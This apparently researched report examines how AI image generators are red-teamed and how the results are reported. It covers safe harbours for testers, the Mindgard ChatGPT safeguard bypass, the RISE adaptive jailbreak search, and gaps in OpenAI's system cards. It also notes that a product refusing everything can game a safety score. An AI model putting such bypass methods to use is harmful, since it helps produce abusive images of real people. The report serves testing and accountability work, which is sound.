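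Denis Shilov, White Circle's founder, argues that outside tests should be compulsory because developers have a conflict of interest. In remarks reported by Infobae, he said that the laboratories that build these systems also evaluate them, publish the results and set the standards. OpenAI's system cards give his argument some support, because they report results from an automated grader but omit its error rates, which an outside evaluator could measure.

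White Circle would gain customers from compulsory tests, and hiring a firm doesn't remove the conflict of interest. A tester has a reason to go easy on a developer that might hire it again, and to exaggerate the danger if it also sells protection. A regulator could reduce both problems by choosing the tester and requiring people to confirm the reported violations.

The argument for testing inside the company rests on access, secrecy and speed. OpenAI could run each of its checks separately and count the violations each one caught, which no outsider can do on the public service. By testing before release, a developer can also find failures before they harm anyone. With internal testing, fewer people see the prompts that get past the safeguards, and publishing those prompts would help abusers. OpenAI replaced Images 2.5 with 2.6 within about two months, so a slow outside evaluation may describe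 an outdated product.

These are good reasons for developers to test their own products, but they don't justify excluding outsiders. A company can give an outside team access to an unreleased model under a confidentiality agreement. If time is short, the team could label a random sample of the developer's test images and run one adaptive attack on the finished product. That would check the two parts of OpenAI's evidence that are hardest to assess from its system cards.

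### Protecting testers who act in good faith

Researchers who test without permission can lose their accounts or face legal threats. In January 2024, Gary Marcus and the artist Reid Southen wrote in IEEE Spectrum that Midjourney had banned Southen after he investigated whether its product reproduced copyrighted film images. A suspension can end a study before the researcher has made enough attempts to estimate a success rate.

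*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) proposes that AI companies make a legal commitment not to sue researchers who act in good faith and follow the rules for disclosing vulnerabilities, and a technical commitment not to suspend their accounts for this work. Universities or other independent bodies could vet researchers, so that companies couldn't just approve the ones they favor, and researchers could appeal against suspensions.

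The main objection to relaxing account suspensions is that an abuser could claim to be a researcher. Vetting reduces that risk but favours people backed by an institution. A company's promise also cannot protect a tester from prosecution for making CSAM, or from a legal claim by a person whose photograph the tester used.

The EU Code of Practice contains a narrower version of this protection. Signatories promise not to retaliate against the independent evaluators they give access to, if the evaluators meet conditions such as following a disclosure policy. This gives little protection to someone who tests an image generator without an invitation.

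*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposes a standard form for reporting flaws, company programmes that accept reports of a wide range of flaws and protect the people who report them, and a centre that passes each report to every company the flaw may affect. White Circle's experience shows why a centre could help. According to Infobae, it shared its results with some laboratories through mutual contacts, so whether a company received a warning depended partly on whom White Circle knew.

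Mindgard's *OpenAI ChatGPT Content Safety Explicit Image Bypass* (2026) describes a way around ChatGPT's safeguards that produced sexualised images of real and fictitious people. Mindgard found the bypass on 1 January 2026, reported it to OpenAI on 28 January and published its notice on 19 February. The timeline lists no reply or fix.

OpenAI had 22 days between Mindgard's report and publication. Software researchers commonly allow 90 days, which gives a company time to fix a flaw before attackers learn about it. A shorter deadline can be justified if people are already abusing the flaw, or if the published account leaves out the details needed to reproduce it. But Mindgard had taken 27 days to report the problem.

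Repairs to an image generator are also harder to verify than repairs to ordinary software, because blocking one prompt may leave many similar ones working, as it did after Mindgard's report of May 2026. A useful disclosure process would therefore give the researcher a contact person and let them test the repair with new prompts before the company closes the report.

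## What a red-teaming report should disclose

Outsiders learn little from a thorough test if the published report omits the facts needed to interpret it. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) compares public accounts of six red-teaming exercises, which covered Microsoft's Bing Chat, OpenAI's GPT-4, DeepMind's Gopher, two versions of Anthropic's Claude, and various models at the hacker conference DEF CON. None of the exercises focused on an image generator, but the gaps the paper found in these accounts would be just as serious in a report on one.

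The organisations published examples of harmful output from only three of the six exercises. For one of the three, Anthropic released a full set of 38,961 attacks. That set may still cover a narrow range of harms, because some testers had little time and kept returning to the kinds that were easy to provoke.

Organisations usually disclosed what they paid crowdworkers but not what they spent on experts. Some experts tested versions of the model without safety guardrails, so their results describe the model alone, not the product people use.

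Feffer and colleagues found the six exercises by searching reports and news stories, so the sample may not be typical. Companies may also record much more than they publish, so the comparison is evidence of poor disclosure rather than poor testing. The researchers accept that companies may use red teaming effectively in private, but argue that offering it as an answer to every concern "verges on security theater".

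### Questions for before, during and after a test

Feffer and colleagues wrote a bank of questions for each stage of a red-teaming exercise. Before it starts, the organisers should state which version of the model they will test, which guardrails are in place, what threat they are considering and what would count as success. During the exercise, they should record who the testers are, what incentives they have, and whether their time, computing power and access match those of a real attacker. Afterwards, they should explain what they found, what the exercise cost, what they are withholding, who will fix the problems and how anyone will check the fixes.

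A report should state the threshold of acceptable risk, which the organisers should set before testing. A developer that measures a failure rate of 1.6 percent before choosing a threshold can choose one that the model passes. OpenAI's cards for Images 2.0 and 2.5 do not state an acceptable rate for prohibited images.

The question bank covers the criteria for success but not how often the judge is wrong, what counts as one attempt, or how uncertain the success rate is. A tester could answer every question and still publish a success rate of 100 percent that falls to zero under a better judge, as happened with the curiosity-driven attack.

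One argument against requiring too much disclosure is that people may share less about weaknesses if they see red teaming as an audit, a warning Feffer and colleagues cite from earlier work on computer security. This is a good reason to keep some discussion of weaknesses private, but a much weaker reason to withhold the number of prompts or the judge's error rate, since neither reveals what a tester said in confidence.

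### Guidance from the technology industry

The Tech Coalition's *Transparency reporting for generative AI* (2026) adapts an existing voluntary framework for reporting on child sexual abuse so that AI model developers can use it. It recommends that developers describe their red teaming, name outside collaborators, and explain which model updates lead them to test again.

The coalition also suggests counting abuse material found through red teaming separately from material linked to users. Otherwise, more thorough testing would look like more abuse. Suppose a company sends the authorities 600 reports one year, 450 of them from its own tests, and 900 the next, 750 of them from tests. The total rises by half, but the number of reports about users stays at 150.

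The coalition recommends that every company disclose counts of material, accounts and reports, but it does not ask for the number of attempts behind a red-teaming result. It lists Stability AI's child-safety page as an example of robust reporting, although the company's summary of its tests omits the number of prompts and attempts. A company can therefore follow the guidance and still report a result of zero without the number of attempts needed to interpret it. Member companies fund the coalition and have little reason to set themselves a stricter requirement.

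STREAM, a reporting standard for evaluations of chemical and biological risk, could be a model for stricter rules. It would apply most directly to OpenAI's tests of whether a picture can help a novice make a toxin. For intimate images or gore, a similar standard would have to require more detail about who or what judged the images, because reasonable people disagree about what such pictures show.

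### What OpenAI and White Circle published

The table compares OpenAI's April 2026 card for Images 2.0, its September card for Images 2.5, and the RISE preprint by Kharlapenko and colleagues.

| | Images 2.0 | Images 2.5 | RISE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version tested | Standard and thinking modes | Two named models, mode not stated | Named models, with the moderation setting for GPT-Image-2 |
| Safeguards | Described, with a catch rate for each check | Described, with combined results only | Commercial services, tested from outside |
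| Results by harm | No | Nine policy areas | Five categories |
| Number of prompts | 3,112 | Not stated | Not stated for commercial systems |
| Attack method | Prewritten prompts | Fixed set of prompts | Adaptive search |
| Attack budget | 3,112 images in standard mode, 6,944 in thinking mode | Not stated | Usually 2,500 requests for the search, then 1,500 for nudity |
| Judge | Automated grader, consensus of ten judgements | Automated, few details | Gemini, with human review of some results |
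| Judge's error rates | No | Warning that labels may be wrong, but no rates | Precision and recall |
| Uncertainty | No | Significance tests | No intervals for commercial systems |
| Outside testers | A bioweapons expert, employer not stated | None named | White Circle is independent of the developers |
| Acceptable requests refused | No | No | No |
| Stated limits | Prompts do not represent normal use | Also label errors, uneven sample sizes and a fixed test set | Main comparison covers only female nudity, and rebuilt attacks may be weaker |

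OpenAI's disclosure improved in some ways between April and September. The September card shows which policy areas have the most failures and which differences between versions are statistically significant. It also has a section on training data and a short statement of the test's limitations.

But OpenAI left out several facts that it had published in April. The September card defines "Total Prompts" and has a column for it, but omits the number. The overall failure rates are consistent with a list of 3,112 prompts, the same number as in April, with 34 failures for the larger 2.5 model, 44 for Flare and 51 for Images 2.0. Other totals would also fit, and it is unclear whether OpenAI reused the April list. Publishing the total would not help an attacker, so safety does not explain the omission.

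OpenAI also no longer describes how the grader reached a consensus or gives the size of the image set used to test its biological-risk monitor, which was 772 in April. It no longer gives separate catch rates for the prompt check and the image check, so the combined result could stay the same if one got worse while the other improved. A worse image check would help attackers who disguise their wording, because they depend mainly on that check failing.

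OpenAI also makes the September results harder to read by labeling a higher share of blocked requests as better. The larger 2.5 model blocked 21.9 percent of requests, compared with 23.1 percent for Images 2.0, so by that label it got significantly worse. But the share of requests that produced a safe picture rose from 75.2 to 77.0 percent, and the share in which the user received a prohibited picture did not rise. Fewer blocks can therefore be a good sign, and a report should explain which combination of outcomes counts as an improvement.

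The change since 2025 is larger. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025), which accompanied ChatGPT's first native image generator, named outside red teamers from OpenAI's Red Teaming Network and the company Scale AI, and it reported measurements of over-refusal. The cards for Images 2.0 and 2.5 include neither. OpenAI may still do both kinds of testing, but readers can't tell from those cards.

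White Circle's reporting has similar gaps. Kharlapenko and colleagues correctly note that a confidence interval should be based on the number of prompts, not the number of requests, but they publish neither the interval nor the exact number of prompts for commercial systems. They should publish their prompt count, especially since they criticise OpenAI for leaving out its own. For example, their two second-stage percentages for nudity on DALL·E 3 are consistent with both 450 and 495 prompts.

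### What a reader needs

The following items appear in published guidance.

| Item | Why a reader needs it | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Exact version and safeguards tested | Images 2.5 and 2.6 both include a model called Flare | Feffer and colleagues |
| Harms and attackers covered | A test of intimate images is not evidence about gore | Feffer and colleagues |
| Acceptable failure rate, set in advance | A developer could otherwise accept whatever rate it found | Feffer and colleagues |
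| Who the testers are and what they stand to gain | Developers and security firms both have an interest in the result | Feffer and colleagues |
| Attack method, access and resources | The failure of a weak attack proves little | Feffer and colleagues |
| Repairs and how the tester will check them | Blocking one prompt may leave similar prompts working | Feffer and colleagues |
| Withheld details and the reason for withholding them | A reader can then tell a precaution from an oversight | Feffer and colleagues |
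| Abuse material from red teaming, counted separately | More testing could otherwise look like more abuse | Tech Coalition |
| Updates that require a new test | A reader can then tell when the result is out of date | Tech Coalition |

Neither document requires or recommends disclosing the items in the next table. We infer the need for them from what has gone wrong in tests of image generators.

| Item | Why a reader needs it |
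|---|---|
| Dates of the first and last requests | A provider can change its safeguards without renaming the model |
| Number of prompts for each combination of harm, language and input | A broad test can have only a few prompts where the risk is greatest |
| Definition of an attempt, including how refusals count | The same images can give very different success rates |
| Numbers of successes and attempts, with a confidence interval | A percentage can hide a very small sample |
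| Judge's criteria, threshold, precision and recall | A change in the threshold can change the result without any change in the product |
| Results of repeated runs | An adaptive attack may do better or worse by luck |
| Runs that failed or stopped early | Reporting only the best run exaggerates an attack's reliability |
| Result on a deliberately weakened system | This shows whether the attack works at all |
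| Failures fixed and added since the previous version | Equal totals can hide different changes |
| Share of acceptable requests refused | A product can get a perfect safety score by refusing everything |

The report should state the threshold, because a reader who sees only the success rate cannot tell whether false alarms or missed violations are more likely to have distorted it. In Kharlapenko and colleagues' results for graphic violence on Nano Banana 2, raising Gemini's threshold from 0.7 to 0.8 increased precision from 38 to 55 percent but cut recall from 75 to 55 percent.

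Three RISE runs against the same local test system, with 2,500 requests each, had an average success rate of 4.75 percent by Gemini's scoring, with a standard deviation of 0.41 percentage points. A separate run of 2,500 requests reached 3.67 percent. A developer that got the higher rate for one version and the lower rate for the next might report an improvement even if the product had not changed.

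The preprint is more open than most about incomplete work. The researchers say the project included failed pilot runs, and that they stopped the hate and suicide tests on DALL·E 3 early because those violations were easy to find. Stopping early is reasonable when the goal is to show that a weakness exists. But if a tester stops whenever the success rate looks high, the reported rate will tend to be too high, so readers need to know the stopping rule.

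Most of these items take almost no effort to report, because a competent tester already has them. Measuring the judge's error rate, repeating runs and testing a weakened system take extra work. A small team that cannot do this extra work can still publish a useful finding, such as a confirmed failure, but it should not present the result as a precise comparison between products.

### Extra items for an erased concept

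A claim that a developer has erased a concept needs more explanation. Neither set of guidance covers erasure, so these items are also inferences from published tests:

- **The claim itself.** The developer should say whether it claims to have suppressed the concept or removed it, because different tests apply.
- **The original and edited models.** Readers need the exact versions, the erasure method and its settings, since the same method can give different results when another team trains it.
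- **Where the change is.** This determines whether the erasure survives a download.
- **The words and pictures used for erasure.** A test that uses the same ones does not show how well the erasure generalises. If they would identify people who asked to have their likeness erased, an independent evaluator can check them instead.
- **Results for ordinary prompts on both models.** These show whether the erasure had any effect and whether an attack does better than simply asking.
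- **How the tester adapted each attack.** Prompts found on another model usually make a weaker test than a new search on the edited one.
- **Seeds and samplers.** A concept can stay hidden with one seed or sampler and appear with another.
- **The cost of relearning.** The tester should give the number of pictures and training steps needed to recover the concept, and the same figures for a comparison model.
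- **What the model can still draw.** The list of retained concepts should include some that the developer did not protect during training.

For an open-weight model, the developer should also publish a hash of the edited weights. Anyone who downloads the model can then check that they have the version in the report and not a later copy with the same name.

### Publishing enough to check a result

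A complete report would let another team repeat the test, but could also help people make abusive images. Kharlapenko and colleagues plan to release the code for RISE, their local test system, and the judge's criteria for nudity, graphic violence and self-injury. They withhold the strategies RISE discovered, the final prompts, the unsafe images, and the criteria for hate and suicide. They say they coordinate with affected companies before publication.

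Red teams have good reason to withhold their strategies as well as their prompts, since each strategy can produce many new prompts. Publishing only the method still carries risk. When the researchers replaced RISE's starting strategy with a minimal instruction and removed its guidelines for developing new strategies, its success rate on the local system fell from 3.67 to 0.3 percent. This suggests that the general guidance supplies much of the skill a novice attacker lacks. Publishing that guidance may help attackers for longer than publishing a single prompt, which a developer can block.

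With the planned release, outsiders could repeat the local experiments. They could not check the most important claim, that people confirmed that 13.33 percent of prompts produced violations on DALL·E 3, because they would not have the prompts or the images. They would have to trust labels from White Circle's own staff or run a new search, which might find different weaknesses.

White Circle had the same problem with FGPI and JANUS, and could test only reconstructions of them. The FGPI paper reported a success rate of 85.71 percent on DALL·E 3 without releasing the code or training data needed to check it.

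Giving vetted researchers access to the prompts is a good compromise, because another team can check a result without the prompts appearing on a public website. Prompts from an attack called DREAM are available only for academic safety research, and White Circle was able to test 2,048 of them on newer products. NSFW-200, a collection of about 200 explicit prompts, is also available only for research, and its users may not redistribute it. White Circle used it to reproduce SneakyPrompt's published success rate on an older model.

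Restricting access to vetted users favours people backed by an institution, and one careless user could still leak the whole collection. Ordinary vetting is not enough for images that are illegal to possess, which only a legally authorised body could hold.

A tester can make a result easier to check without sharing the wording of the prompts by publishing a table with one row per prompt. Each row would give the category, language, number of images, refusals, judge scores and human labels. Readers could then recalculate every success rate, try different thresholds, and see whether a few prompts account for most of the failures. If the table would show offenders where a product is weakest, the tester could combine small categories. The Tech Coalition likewise advises companies to leave out details that offenders could exploit.

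The tester could also publish a hash of the sealed prompt file on the day the test ends. Anyone who later gets access to the file can recalculate the hash and confirm that the tester has not replaced the prompts. This doesn't show that the prompts were well chosen or that the judge was accurate, so an independent team would still need to relabel a random sample of the images.

### How long a result lasts

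A red-teaming result describes a product as it was during testing. OpenAI's card for Images 2.5 is dated 8 September 2026, and the company announced Images 2.6 only 57 days later. The new version can make animated GIFs, keep reference images between requests and export drawings as SVG files, according to ETV Bharat's *Images 2.6* (2026).

Animation, SVG output and stored photographs create cases that a test of still pictures would miss. Each frame of an animation may be acceptable while the sequence shows something prohibited. An SVG file stores a drawing as written instructions, so a check designed for ordinary pictures may need to convert it first. If the product keeps a photograph for later requests, a user could follow a harmless edit with an abusive one, so the tester needs to find out whether the product checks the photograph again. OpenAI lists safety evaluations among the subjects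 of its card for Images 2.6.

Results can also become outdated even if the model's name stays the same. Kharlapenko and colleagues observe that developers often block prompts that once worked, and OpenAI says it has continuously improved the model that checks images. A report that names DALL·E 3 but gives no test date may describe safeguards that have since changed.

The attacker's tools change as well. PGJ originally used GPT-4 to rewrite prompts, but GPT-4 now refuses the task, so White Circle had to use another model to repeat the attack. Without a positive control, someone who reran the original code today might find no violations and wrongly conclude that the image generator had improved, when the attack was no longer running properly.

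Repeating a full adaptive test after every update would take many requests. A search like RISE, using both stages, takes 4,000 requests for one kind of harm or 20,000 for five, so testing weekly updates for all five would take more than a million requests a year for a single product. A developer could instead run a fixed list of prompts after every change, and repeat the adaptive search after a new model, a major change to the safeguards, a new type of input or output, or the publication of a stronger attack. The report should state which events would trigger a new search, so readers know when the developer would stop relying on the result.

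Open-weight models are different because a downloaded copy does not change. A confirmed failure still applies to that copy even if the developer later releases a safer version. A passing result can still become outdated, because people can keep attacking the same weights with methods that did not exist when the developer tested them.
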